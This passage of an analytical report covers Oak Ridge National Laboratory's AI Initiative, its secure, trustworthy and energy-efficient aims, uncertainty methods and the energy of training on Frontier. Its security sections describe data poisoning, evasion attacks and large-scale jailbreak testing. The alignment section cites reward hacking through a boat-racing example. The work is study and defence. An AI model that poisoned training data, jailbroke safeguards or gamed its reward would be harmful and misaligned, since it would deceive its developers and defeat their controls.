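# Oak Ridge National Laboratory's aim of secure, trustworthy and energy-efficient AI

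## The laboratory, its AI Initiative and the origin of the three aims

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) is a US Department of Energy (DOE) research laboratory in Tennessee, which the company UT-Battelle manages for the department. Its main fields are neutron science, computing, advanced materials and nuclear science. Since 2023 ORNL has said that its artificial intelligence research pursues secure, trustworthy and energy-efficient AI for science and national security, and the phrase is now a statement of purpose on the home page of its AI research programme, the *AI Initiative*. ORNL launched the programme in 2018 and ran it for about five years under other headings, so a reader can check which parts of the three aims were new in 2023 and which renamed existing work.

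### The laboratory and its discretionary money

DOE has 17 national laboratories with more than 50,000 employees, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, ORNL's supercomputing centre. ORNL is one of the ten overseen by the department's Office of Science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Program FY 2025 Completed Projects* describes the laboratory as DOE's "largest multiprogram science, technology, and energy laboratory". The qualifiers matter because ORNL is not DOE's largest laboratory by cost. Its costs for the year were about $2.1 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). That is more than the costs of thirteen other laboratories but well below those of Sandia, Los Alamos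 and Lawrence Livermore, the three that work on nuclear weapons.

Most of a DOE laboratory's money comes from sponsors for specific purposes, but Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) is research that the laboratory chooses itself. The laboratory pays for it out of overhead, through a percentage charge on the work it does for sponsors. The Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of DOE, began the practice to give laboratories some discretion, so that they could react quickly to new science and keep good staff. DOE made it a formal programme in 1985 and gave it its present name in 1991. The U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* caps spending at 6 percent of a laboratory's DOE funds, and DOE must agree to each project before work starts. ORNL spent $65.35 million on 217 LDRD projects in fiscal year 2025. That was 3.07 percent of its costs, compared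 with an average of 4.25 percent across the 17 laboratories.

The AI Initiative is one portfolio within this budget. Its director, Prasanna Balaprakash, describes it on his ORNL staff page as a "multimillion-dollar" LDRD portfolio of more than 10 projects and over 50 researchers. An average LDRD project at ORNL cost about $300,000 in fiscal year 2025, so ten average projects would cost roughly $3 million a year, though projects in a flagship programme may well be larger. The three aims began as the programme of this fairly small internal fund. ORNL already counted more than 300 staff using AI or machine learning in January 2020, so many of its AI users work outside the Initiative.

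AI research at Oak Ridge is much older than that fund. AIwire (2025) traces it to the laboratory's first Applied Artificial Intelligence Project, in 1979.

### The Initiative before 2023

ORNL named David Womble as the Initiative's first director in 2017. Its flyer *Accelerating Scientific Discovery and National Security with Artificial Intelligence* (May 2018) makes the case for the new programme under four headings: expertise, infrastructure, data, and applications and mission need. The expertise included ten patents, two industry awards and working groups on machine learning and on neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates the brain). The main infrastructure was Summit, a supercomputer that ORNL was about to switch on. Data would come from instruments such as the Spallation Neutron Source, which fires neutrons at samples to study materials. The applications ranged from materials science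 to satellite imagery and cyber security. The case relied on ORNL's rare machines, its rare data and the people who could use them. The flyer does not discuss whether scientists could rely on an AI model, how to defend one against attack, or how much power it would draw.

In January 2020 the laboratory issued a new version, *Artificial Intelligence for Science and National Security*, with the same four headings and much of the same text. The three aims do not appear in it either.

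By June 2022 the Initiative had a more technical plan, which Womble, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2022) described in *AI Initiative at ORNL*. They argued that computer simulation had grown into a discipline of its own partly because its users needed robust results, whereas AI had plenty of libraries and open-source software "but very little focus on correct/robust use". They split the Initiative's research into two thrusts. The scientific discovery thrust was to design new materials and processes. The robust engineering and science thrust dealt with decisions in complex, changing systems, and included smart facilities and digital twins (computer models that mirror a physical system). The plan also had three themes, which were "science-informed" models that respect known physics; "exascale" algorithms for computers that do more than a quintillion calculations a second; and "edge" models that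 run on or near the instrument producing the data.

Across both thrusts ran a crosscut that Womble and colleagues named assurance, ORNL's label at the time for work on whether an AI model can be relied on. It had four components:

- uncertainty quantification, which attaches a measure of confidence to a model's output;
- verification and validation, which check that a system works as specified and that it is the right system for its purpose;
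- explainability and interpretability, which show what a prediction rests on;
- causal analysis, which looks for causes behind the correlations in data.

### How the phrase appeared in 2023

Womble retired, and Prasanna Balaprakash took over in March 2023. Balaprakash had been a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, another DOE laboratory. He did not use the three aims at first, though he may have brought them with him. In the appointment notice, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Balaprakash named director of ORNL's Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, he promised "foundational, scalable and applied technologies", which is close to the notice's description of his research group at Argonne. A speaker biography, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Prasanna Balaprakash* (2023), uses the same three adjectives.

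A longer version of the phrase appeared in June 2023, in ORNL's article on *AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, a report that the DOE laboratories had just published, based on workshops in 2022 with over 1,000 participants. In the article, which an index page of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility dates to 13 June, Balaprakash called for AI systems that are "safe, robust, transparent, trustworthy and energy efficient". Three of these five qualities appear in his undated opinion piece, *Artificial intelligence research must remain an American priority*, where he named "three pillars of AI — safety, trustworthiness and energy-efficiency". He also wrote that he had recently joined ORNL and that the DOE report was "recently released", which puts the piece in the summer or early autumn of 2023.

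Other documents give firmer dates. The web page for the Initiative's fortnightly talks, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL AI Seminar Series* (2023), gives the series' goal as advances in "safe, trustworthy, and energy-efficient AI research". It lists a talk on 19 October 2023 as the next one, so the text was in place by then. ORNL's account of a White House roundtable in the summer of 2023, *AI director featured at White House roundtable, Capitol Hill briefings*, reports that Balaprakash spoke on the same three subjects. This is weaker evidence, because ORNL wrote the account later and may have used newer wording to describe the earlier talk.

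The organisers of ORNL's yearly AI workshop with its partner universities reused their announcement, which makes changes to it easy to see. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL AI Workshop 2019* (2019) opens with AI's recent successes in recognising faces, translating languages and driving cars, credits them to large data sets, large clusters of processors and complex models, and then invites researchers to present new work. Georgia Tech's *ORNL Core Universities AI Workshop 2023* (2023) has nearly the same opening and the same invitation, but adds a sentence between them saying that, for wider use in science, "the community is looking for safe, trustworthy, and energy-efficient AI".

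The 2023 workshop took place in Atlanta on 31 October and 1 November. Georgia Tech reported that it began a day after President Biden released his executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The workshop page still lists the registration deadline as "TBA", so the organisers almost certainly wrote the new sentence before the order came out. Together with the seminar page, this shows that ORNL was using the three-part formula before the order, by more than a week on the strictest reading and probably by some months.

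The origin of "secure" is harder to trace. The word enters the formula in *Advancing Secure, Trustworthy, and Energy-Efficient AI for Science and Technology*, a slide deck that Balaprakash (2023) used to present the Initiative at a workshop on AI in solar energy on 31 October 2023, one day after an executive order with "secure" in its name. ORNL could have borrowed the word from the order, which may have helped "secure" prevail over "safe", but security was already on the laboratory's agenda. In July, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Generative AI for Science Workshop* (2023), Balaprakash gave a keynote on threats to AI data, models and processes under the heading "Securing the Future of AI". On 27 September, ORNL announced its Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER), which expands the laboratory's existing AI initiative, according to the announcement carried by FORNL.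 The change from "safe" to "secure" was also not consistent. Ramki Kannan, the ORNL scientist who helped organise the Atlanta workshop, described its subject as methods that prioritise "safety, trustworthiness, and energy efficiency". In *ORNL supports executive order for safe, secure and trustworthy AI*, the laboratory commented that the order "aligns nicely" with the Initiative.

### The scheme of 2023 and its forerunners

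In the deck of 31 October, Balaprakash drew the Initiative as three application areas resting on three aims, each with three sub-items. The slide misprints two of the sub-items as "Casual reasoning" and "Uncertainty qualifications". *Overview of ORNL AI's Initiative* (Balaprakash, 2023), the abstract for a talk that December, gives the intended terms, and the table follows it.

| Part of the scheme | Contents |
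|---|---|
| Application areas | Scientific discovery and complex systems; experimental facilities; national security |
| Aim: secure | Alignment; cybersecurity; robustness |
| Aim: trustworthy | Validation and verification; uncertainty quantification; causal reasoning |
| Aim: energy-efficient | Scalability; edge computing; co-design |

Alignment here means matching an AI system's goals and behaviour to scientific and human intentions. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under faults, unusual inputs or attack. Co-design means designing hardware, software and algorithms together.

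The application areas reorganize the 2022 thrusts. Scientific discovery carries over, the area of complex systems and facilities derives from the engineering thrust, and national security, previously listed among the use cases, becomes a separate area.

Trustworthiness is largely a new name for assurance, since three of the four assurance components of 2022 became its three sub-items. The fourth, explainability and interpretability, was dropped from the scheme, although Balaprakash kept a slide headed "Assurance" in the same deck that lists explainability alongside uncertainty quantification, verification and validation, and privacy.

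The topics under the energy-efficiency aim were already in the laboratory's AI plans, but saving energy became a reason for pursuing them only later. Womble and colleagues listed scalability as one of five strategic directions, placed edge AI under another called workflow, and included co-design with hardware among basic research topics. They did not present any of the three as a way to save electricity. Their example of edge computing was about speed. A team under Frank Liu put a machine-learning model on a reprogrammable chip at the Spallation Neutron Source to predict errant beams. It produced an answer 60 nanoseconds after the last signal arrived, while ordinary processors usually take milliseconds. Balaprakash later tied energy-efficient methods to AI's growing demand for computing and to sustainability goals in the 2023 opinion piece.

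That leaves security as the main addition, though parts of it were already in the 2022 deck. Womble and colleagues listed robustness under assurance, and cybersecurity as a use for AI, alongside nonproliferation and the analysis of maps and satellite images. In 2023 the focus moved to defending AI systems themselves. Balaprakash's slide on CAISER covers unauthorised access to AI data and models, and attackers who poison them. Alignment fits oddly under "secure", and it has no counterpart among the strategic directions or research topics of 2022, where the nearest entry is "ethics and privacy". The most likely explanation is that the heading was "safe" until autumn 2023 and the contents stayed when the word changed. Balaprakash's deck still has a slide on alignment titled "Safe AI".

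A later abstract, *Overview of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's AI Initiative* (Balaprakash, 2025), divides the programme into science applications and "cross-cutting assurance", and puts all three aims under assurance. Trustworthiness therefore matches the 2022 assurance crosscut method by method, but in the programme's structure all three aims together take the place of that crosscut.

The titles of finished projects suggest that the research partly changed along with the headings. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Program FY 2023 Completed Projects Report* (2024) lists seven AI projects that ended that year. Most were scientific applications, such as plant traits and atomistic models; one was on uncertainty quantification and none was on security. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026) lists six that ended in fiscal year 2025, of which three are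 about security and two more have "assurance" or "trustworthy" in the title. Some of this difference may be due to reclassification. The 2023 report has a separate initiative for emerging and cyber security technologies, which is gone from the 2025 report, and ORNL may have moved its projects into the AI portfolio. Two of the three security projects, on automated cyber defence and on interconnected systems, also have lower serial numbers than AI projects that had already finished in 2023, so they probably began before Balaprakash arrived. Only the third, "Artificial Intelligence Models Vulnerability Research at Scale", has a title that is clearly about protecting AI itself.

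## What ORNL means by secure and by trustworthy AI

In ORNL's 2023 scheme, secure AI means alignment, cybersecurity and robustness, and trustworthy AI means verification and validation, uncertainty quantification and causal reasoning. Most of ORNL's security research is on models that somebody may be trying to break, while most of its trustworthiness research is on how far a user can rely on a model that nobody is attacking. Alignment does not fit this distinction and has the least research behind it of the six topics.

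### Alignment

In his October 2023 slides, Balaprakash defined alignment as ensuring that AI systems' goals and behaviours "align with science and human values and intentions". He listed the difficulties as defining human values, transferring them to a machine, and letting the machine adapt as values change. AI safety researchers use the word in much the same way, but without mentioning science. The abstract of his December talk, which Boise State University posted, mentions only "alignment with scientific goals". Aligning AI with scientific goals is an easier problem for a laboratory, because a scientist can state the goal of an experiment more precisely than anyone can state human values.

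ORNL has published little research on alignment. The 2023 deck has a slide on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. *ORNL's AI Initiative*, a late-2024 deck by Balaprakash, illustrates misalignment with a link to an OpenAI page on faulty reward functions. OpenAI's example was a boat-racing program that collected points by going in circles and never finished the race. The same deck presents ORNL work on uncertainty, causal models and privacy, but no project on alignment. Six AI Initiative projects ended in fiscal year 2025. ORNL (2026) published summaries of five, none of them about alignment, and withheld the results of the sixth, on vulnerabilities in AI models.

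### CAISER's two questions

CAISER does most of the work on the security of AI systems themselves. Balaprakash describes the centre's field as the intersection of AI and cybersecurity research, and divides it into threats to AI systems and threats from them.

*Turning AI into something we can trust*, a feature in ORNL's magazine, explains two kinds of attack on AI systems. In one, data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. For example, a model that screens software for malware learns from programs labeled legitimate or malicious. If an attacker gets malicious code into the legitimate examples, the model learns to accept similar code, and the attacker's program later passes the screening. An ordinary accuracy test may miss the problem because the model still sorts most other programs correctly. Edmon Begoli, CAISER's director, said his team had carried out such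 attacks at ORNL and published a paper on poisoning language models that classify text.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a model's input, not the model itself. According to Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) in *Lantern*, researchers have known since 2013 that a change to an image can be nearly invisible to people and still completely change a model's output. Begoli described a photograph of himself that CAISER had modified. People still recognised him, but a biometric system identified him as somebody else. Poisoning and evasion need different defences. Controlling where training data comes from helps against poisoning, but evasion also works on a model trained on clean data.

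CAISER's main example of a threat from AI is the deepfake, a fabricated image or video of a real person. Begoli said a colleague had made a convincing fake video of him in two hours for about $20. He thought detection usually came too late and public education was the most effective tool so far.

ORNL also studies threats from AI outside CAISER. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025), by Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, examines AI agents in cyber conflict. Their *Living Off the LLM* (2025), prepared under ORNL's Emerging and Cyber Security Technologies initiative, describes how language models will change attackers' tactics.

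### What CAISER produced in 2025 and 2026

CAISER's best-documented products from these two years are tools for testing models. Young and colleagues built Lantern, a workbench on which a tester designs an evasion attack against a single image and sees the result at once. They argue that a real attacker wants to get one particular image past one particular model, and will adjust the attack until it works. Researchers usually measure attacks by their success rate over a large set of images instead. Young and colleagues took the attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, and added the interface. Their evidence is two worked examples, one with a vehicle and one with a face. These show that tuning an attack by hand can make it harder to notice, but not how often a hand-tuned attack beats an automated one.

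*ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (Jamison, 2026) reported in March 2026 on Photon, which is built to test AI models at high volume. According to ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, it runs many known attacks at once on the Frontier supercomputer and concentrates on those that work. It can try 60,000 "jailbreak" prompts (inputs designed to unlock behaviour that a model's developer has restricted) an hour, and it kept 1,920 graphics processors busy more than 95 percent of the time. Both figures describe speed, but the announcement does not name the models that CAISER tested or give the number of weaknesses it found, so an outsider cannot tell whether Photon finds flaws that human testers would miss.

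Some of those results may exist in restricted form. ORNL classed the results of the withheld vulnerability project as Controlled Unclassified Information, a US government label for material that is not secret but can't be freely distributed. Begoli and Jack Hutchins, the two researchers quoted in the Photon announcement, were on the project team, so Photon probably came out of it. A laboratory has good reason not to publish a list of working attacks, but the restriction also keeps outsiders from checking the work. ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the CAISER web page, calls CAISER "the nation's premier research center" in its field but gives no evaluation results.

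The AI Initiative's other recent security projects mostly use AI to protect other systems. One team built Cyberwheel, a simulated computer network in which a program learns by trial and error to place decoys that delay an intruder. The program also worked on network layouts not used in its training and, when moved out of the simulation, on a more realistic copy of a network. A second team put small attack detectors on cheap internet-connected devices and combined the detectors' models without pooling the raw data. The combined models detected attacks more accurately than models trained at one site, although the published summary gives no figures.

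Neither summary covers attacks on the defending model itself, which could include evasion. But Begoli told ORNL that CAISER researchers were looking at how to keep advanced malware from defeating AI-based defences.

### PI3NN: prediction intervals from three networks

The clearest example of ORNL's trustworthiness research is PI3NN, a method for quantifying uncertainty. It produces a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*PI3NN*, 2021) developed the method with funding from a DOE mathematics programme and the AI Initiative, two years before ORNL adopted the three aims.

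The first of the three neural networks, *f*, learns the average outcome for each input, as an ordinary prediction model does. The method then adds a constant, *ν*, to its output so that half the training points lie above the shifted prediction and half below. The second network, *u*, trains on the upper half and learns how far above the prediction the points typically lie at each input. The third, *l*, learns the typical distance below it from the lower half. Because the two distances are separate, the interval can reach further in one direction than in the other. At an input *x* it runs

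from *f*(*x*) + *ν* − *β·l*(*x*) to *f*(*x*) + *ν* + *α·u*(*x*).

The numbers *α* and *β* set the coverage. For *N* training points and a coverage of *γ*, the method searches for the *α* that leaves *N*(1 − *γ*)/2 points, rounded up, above the upper limit. It finds *β* in the same way for the lower limit.

Suppose there are 200 training points and the user wants 90 percent coverage, so 10 points should lie beyond each limit. If *α* = 1 leaves 37 points above the upper limit and *α* = 3 leaves 5, the search tries values in between until, say, *α* = 2.3 leaves exactly 10. Suppose the search for *β* ends at 2. If the shifted prediction is 49, with *u* = 6 and *l* = 3, the interval runs from 49 − 2 × 3 = 43 to 49 + 2.3 × 6 = 62.8. For 99 percent coverage, only one point should lie beyond each limit. If *α* rises to 4.6 and *β* to 3.2, the interval widens to run from 39.4 to 76.6.

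With PI3NN, users can change the coverage level without retraining the networks. Many earlier methods built the level into the training, so each new level needed new networks. Their intervals could also cross, with a 95 percent limit falling inside the 90 percent one. In PI3NN, a higher coverage level always gives a wider interval.

Liu and colleagues flag unfamiliar data by setting the starting outputs of both networks, *u* and *l*, to about ten times the normal level. Training pulls the outputs down where there are data but has little effect elsewhere, so the intervals stay wide for inputs unlike the training set. The confidence score is the average interval width in training divided by the width at the new input, with a maximum of 1. If the average width is 20, an input with an interval 80 wide scores 0.25.

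The team first tested coverage on nine standard data sets with a target of 95 percent. Averaged over different network settings, PI3NN covered 94 or 95 percent of the test points on every set, and its worst result with any setting was 87 percent. Three other methods had worst results of 59, 50 and 39 percent. A fourth, which assumes bell-shaped errors, often covered every point because its intervals were too wide. Liu and colleagues did not compare interval widths in this test, arguing that widths are comparable only between methods with equal coverage.

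The researchers tested PI3NN on unfamiliar data using records of US flights from 2008. They trained it to predict delays at the smallest airports, then applied it to larger ones, where taxi times and distances are longer. Its average confidence score was 0.92 for the smallest airports, 0.72 for small hubs, 0.32 for medium hubs and 0.24 for large hubs. Without its special starting values, it scored 0.72 for large hubs. The four rival methods scored 0.83 or more for every airport size, so their scores gave little or no warning that the data was unfamiliar.

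Liu and colleagues' mathematical proof is narrower than these results. It shows that the right *α* and *β* exist when the noise in the data is the same for every input. In that case *u* and *l* would be constants, and a user would not need networks to learn them. The networks are useful when the noise varies, which the proof does not cover. One *α* can still be right everywhere if only the size of the noise varies, but if its shape varies too, the coverage may be right on average and wrong for particular inputs.

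The team also acknowledges that the method has limits. It handles one output at a time, so it is better suited to predicting a temperature than an image. It works less well when extreme values are common, and its intervals are not guaranteed to widen for every unfamiliar input.

In a 2024 slide deck, Balaprakash credits ORNL's uncertainty method with automating neutron diffraction experiments and roughly doubling a beamline's scientific output. The slide includes no explanation of how the team measured this increase.

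### Verification, causal models and private training

For verification, Balaprakash presented a method that tests a network by sampling. The user specifies a property, for example that a small change to an image does not alter its label, and a threshold, such as one failure in a thousand. The program tries random inputs and uses the results to estimate whether the true failure rate is below the threshold. About 3,000 trials without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that it is. The tool on the slide, Provero, came from Teodora Baluta and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, not from ORNL. Its guarantee applies to inputs drawn at random, but an evasion attacker looks for the rare input that fails, so a network can pass this test and still be easy to attack.

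Ayana Ghosh's team does the causal work, which is about materials. Two features of a material may be correlated without either causing the other, and a chemist needs to know which one to change. The team fits equations in which each feature depends on others plus noise, and uses them to suggest which features drive a property. Balaprakash's 2024 examples are phase transitions in perovskites, a family of crystals, and the design of polar molecules for electronics. Statisticians had used such equations for decades, and ORNL's contribution is to apply them to materials. The equations identify causes only under assumptions, such as that no unmeasured factor drives two features at once, so the results still need experimental confirmation.

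Bobby Bridges and his team worked on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record in the training data can affect the finished model. A parameter, *ε*, sets the limit, and a smaller *ε* means more privacy. The standard training method adds noise at every step. Bridges's team instead used the exponential mechanism, which picks a finished model at random, with higher odds for more accurate ones. Nobody can do this exactly for a large neural network, so the team trained a second model, a normalizing flow, to approximate it. According to Balaprakash, the results were about as accurate as the standard method's, with an *ε* a thousand times smaller. ORNL combined two components that other researchers had invented. The formal privacy guarantee applies to the exact mechanism, so the smaller *ε* proves stronger privacy only if somebody can bound the error of the approximation.

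### Where the two words overlap

Cybersecurity involves an attacker, but alignment does not, and robustness, which Balaprakash's December 2023 abstract describes as robustness "against failures", does only sometimes. Alignment would fit at least as well under trustworthiness, since a slide in the October 2023 deck lists "goal alignment" among the checks that make up verification and validation. This supports the explanation that alignment is under security because the heading used to be "safe". The nearest link between alignment and security in ORNL's work is jailbreak testing, which shows whether prompts can get a model past its restrictions but not whether the model had suitable goals to begin with.

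By contrast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats security as part of one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from January 2023.

| NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI | Nearest place in ORNL's 2023 scheme |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Trustworthy: verification and validation, uncertainty quantification |
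| Safe | Secure: alignment, robustness |
| Secure and resilient | Secure: cybersecurity, robustness |
| Accountable and transparent | None |
| Explainable and interpretable | None, though close to causal reasoning |
| Privacy-enhanced | None |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | None |

A model that is easy to poison falls short of being trustworthy under NIST's framework, but ORNL researchers could call it trustworthy if they had measured its uncertainty well, because ORNL's scheme treats poisoning as a matter of security. ORNL does not always use the word this narrowly, since the magazine feature about making AI "something we can trust" covers all three aims.

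The missing items appear elsewhere in ORNL's material. In 2023 Balaprakash named privacy, fairness and transparency as considerations for "Safe AI". By late 2024 he was describing trustworthiness research as work on "uncertainty, validation, causality, and privacy", so privacy had in practice become part of that aim, although the scheme's diagram still omitted it. Fairness remained a consideration and a property that sampling could check, but neither deck listed an ORNL project devoted to it. One likely reason is that many of ORNL's models predict the behaviour of materials, rivers and instruments, where fairness between people is rarely an issue. It is an issue in face recognition, which CAISER studies.

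ORNL still covers part of explainability, under the name of causal reasoning. Ghosh's models look for causes in a material, but in the magazine feature causal reasoning means understanding how an AI model reached its conclusion. Gina Tourassi, ORNL's associate laboratory director for computing, said of this work in the same feature, "I wouldn't say that I have seen tremendous progress in this particular field." She thought that researchers put more effort into improving models' performance than into understanding why a model got better. Her remark probably dates from late 2024, because the feature quotes a chatbot exchange from 30 September 2024 and R&D World's *AI takes center stage at ORNL, where potential meets risk* (2025) retold it the following January.

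ORNL has since finished a project that combined explainability with uncertainty quantification. ORNL reports that Dan Lu's team built a flood model that correctly classified 92 percent of river floods and 93 percent of storm surges. An analysis of the model identified rain and snowmelt runoff as the main causes of flooding in two river basins, which hydrologists can compare with what they know about the rivers. The analysis shows which inputs mattered but not how the network combined them. Explaining how it combined them would be closer to what Tourassi had in mind.

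Researchers elsewhere have made some progress on that harder problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the internal steps behind a language model's answers. They found, for example, that the model chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

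## What ORNL means by energy-efficient AI

ORNL defines energy-efficient AI by a list of research topics and sets no target for how much energy they should save. In October 2023 the topics were scalability, edge computing and co-design. By late 2024 Balaprakash had replaced co-design in the diagram with "novel AI hardware", a narrower label, since co-design also includes software and algorithms. Gina Tourassi kept the wider view in an ORNL magazine feature from about the same time, dividing the problem into hardware that draws less power, software that does the same calculations with less energy, and algorithms that reach an answer by different mathematics.

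Tourassi also distinguished between the energy used to train a model, which is one long job, and the energy used to answer its users, in "billions of short sprints" that each take little power but add up. If an answer took half a watt-hour (an illustrative figure), a billion answers a day would draw an average of 21 megawatts, the same as the feature's figure for the whole Frontier supercomputer. ORNL's two main papers on scalability deal only with training.

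### The energy of one training run

Shaun Gleason, director of ORNL's Partnerships Office, estimated in the feature that a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would take three to four months to train on Frontier. The run would need the entire machine, day and night. At 21 megawatts, 90 days come to

21 MW × 24 hours × 90 days ≈ 45,000 megawatt-hours, or 45 gigawatt-hours,

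and 120 days to about 60 gigawatt-hours. By ORNL's comparison, that is roughly what the city of Oak Ridge uses in the same three or four months.

This estimate assumes that Frontier draws 21 megawatts throughout and never repeats work after a fault. If the 21 megawatts exclude cooling, the total would be higher. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, lists Frontier at 24.6 megawatts during its speed test. That figure would raise the range to 53–71 gigawatt-hours.

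The amount of training text matters even more. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) estimated that training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens (word fragments) would take 120 million quintillion operations. They measured 61.2 trillion operations a second on each processor, counting each of Frontier's 37,632 graphics cards as two processors. At that speed, the whole machine would need about ten months and 150 gigawatt-hours. It could process 6 to 8 trillion tokens in Gleason's three to four months.

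### Does good scaling save energy?

In a late-2024 slide deck, Balaprakash reports "more than 80% efficiency" for trillion-parameter training on Frontier and calls this the "best use of hardware and thus energy efficient". The figure almost certainly comes from Dash and colleagues, who looked for the fastest way to spread a language model over many processors. Training a trillion-parameter model takes at least 14 terabytes of memory, and each processor has 64 gigabytes. The team split every layer across eight processors in the same node, where the connections are fastest, and divided the layers into 64 stages. One copy of the model took 512 processors, and further copies processed other data.

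The stages work like an assembly line, so the later ones are idle at the start of each batch and the earlier ones are idle at the end. With *p* stages and *m* portions of data, the idle time is roughly *p*/*m* of the working time, or 4 percent for 64 stages and 1,600 portions. Idle processors still draw power, so scheduling affects energy use.

But the efficiency in the deck is strong scaling efficiency, not energy efficiency. Strong scaling efficiency is the share of the ideal speed-up that a job of fixed size achieves when it runs on more processors. Dash and colleagues measured 87 percent for the trillion-parameter model on 3,072 processors. If every processor draws constant power, a job's energy use is proportional to the number of processors multiplied by the running time. At 87 percent, the larger run therefore uses 1/0.87 times the energy of the smaller run it is compared with, or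 about 15 percent more. Good scaling limits the extra energy needed to finish sooner, but it doesn't show that the smaller run was energy-efficient.

The share of peak speed is more closely related to energy use. A processor that does twice as many calculations at the same power uses half as much energy per calculation. In a test of ten training steps, the trillion-parameter model ran at 32 percent of the processors' theoretical maximum speed. This figure does not show whether the calculations were necessary. A user would want to know the energy per result, such as the energy needed to train a model to a given accuracy. Dash and colleagues did not measure power or train the model to completion.

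ORNL's climate model shows how far these measures can diverge. In *ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 113 billion parameters to predict weather and climate. Their method cuts the model's large tables of numbers into matching strips of columns and rows. Groups of processors work on different strips and add up the results, so no processor has to assemble the full model. Strong scaling efficiency on 49,152 processors ranged from 41 to 85 percent, compared with runs on 512. A job that takes 100 hours on 512 processors would ideally take just over an hour on 96 times as many. At 41 percent efficiency, it would take about two and a half hours and use 2.4 times as much energy as the slower run.

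| Measure | Trillion-parameter language model | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|
| Strong scaling efficiency | 87% on 3,072 processors | 41–85% on 49,152 processors |
| Share of peak speed | 32% | About 17% (10 billion parameters) and 7% (113 billion), calculated from the reported speeds |
| Energy per result | Not measured | Not measured |

One pass through the training data took the largest ORBIT model 0.8 hours on about two-thirds of Frontier. If those processors drew their share of the machine's 21 megawatts, the pass used roughly 11 megawatt-hours. The benefit of using that energy is harder to judge, because Wang and colleagues compared forecasts with other systems only for their smallest model, which has 115 million parameters. That model's 14-day forecasts scored up to 52 percent better than those of a leading conventional weather model.

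The team showed that larger models learn from fewer examples. In adapting the models to 30-day forecasts, the smallest needed about 76,000 examples to reach a given score, and the 10-billion-parameter model needed 32,800. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could save cost and time. It is unlikely to save energy, because the larger model computes with 87 times as many parameters for each example. If the computing per example grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the larger model did nearly 40 times as much computing to reach the same score.

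In both papers, the better evidence for energy savings comes from software changes. Wang and colleagues cut the time per example for their largest model from 0.97 seconds to less than 0.2 on the same 512 processors. Using less precise numbers halved the time, and the rest of the reduction came from fetching data early and managing memory better. Dash and colleagues gained up to 30 percent in speed by more efficiently computing attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another. Doing the same work on the same processors in less time saves energy unless the processors draw proportionally more power, which neither paper measured.

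Dash and colleagues also identify an obstacle to training one model on all of Frontier. With their layout, the machine would hold 147 copies of the model, and at 1,600 samples of text per copy, each step would process a batch of 235,200 samples. Very large batches can stop a model from learning, and the largest batch they knew of in training an open model was about 8,000 samples. If the 147 copies shared 8,000 samples, each would have about 54 portions for 64 stages, and by the waiting-time formula the processors would be idle more than half the time. Gleason's figure of three to four months therefore also depends on solving this problem.

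ORBIT's successor turns coarse climate data into finer local detail. It is smaller than ORBIT but takes in far more data at once. *ORBIT-2* (2025) reports models of up to 10 billion parameters on up to 32,768 processors. They take inputs of up to 4.2 billion tokens, compared with 188,000 for the leading earlier method. A token here is a small patch of a climate map.

### Edge computing and the neutron experiments

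Edge computing can save energy when a small device near an instrument processes data that would otherwise be sent to a distant data centre. ORNL's figures for edge computing measure time, not energy. The errant-beam predictor at the Spallation Neutron Source responded in 60 nanoseconds, using a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with 8,000 nodes and 10,000 input features. Womble and colleagues did not report the chip's power use.

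Narasinga Rao Miniskar's team at ORNL split the work for a materials-imaging instrument between a small processor beside the instrument and a machine with 16 graphics processors further away. The small processor analyses images as they arrive, at about 64 megabytes a second, and the larger machine retrains the model when the data change. This keeps the frequent, simple task on the low-power device, which is a plausible way to save energy on Tourassi's short sprints.

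The best-known saving at the neutron source comes mainly from a model on Frontier rather than from computing at the edge. Junqi Yin's team developed the model, which analyses live data from TOPAZ, an instrument that studies crystals with neutrons, and detects when an experiment has collected enough. The team scaled it to 4,608 of Frontier's processors. According to Balaprakash's deck, it could shorten experiments by around 30 percent. If every experiment took 30 percent less time, TOPAZ could fit in about 43 percent more of them. Each experiment would use less beam energy, but the neutron source would probably run for just as many hours, and a full account would have to add Frontier's electricity.

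Energy is a stricter limit for a device that runs on a battery. According to GovCIO's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab's Pioneer Approach to AI*, CAISER is developing very small models for surveillance drones and long-term sensor networks. Whatever electricity costs, a model that draws too much power would shorten a drone's flight or drain a sensor's battery.

### Hardware, from Frontier to brain-inspired chips

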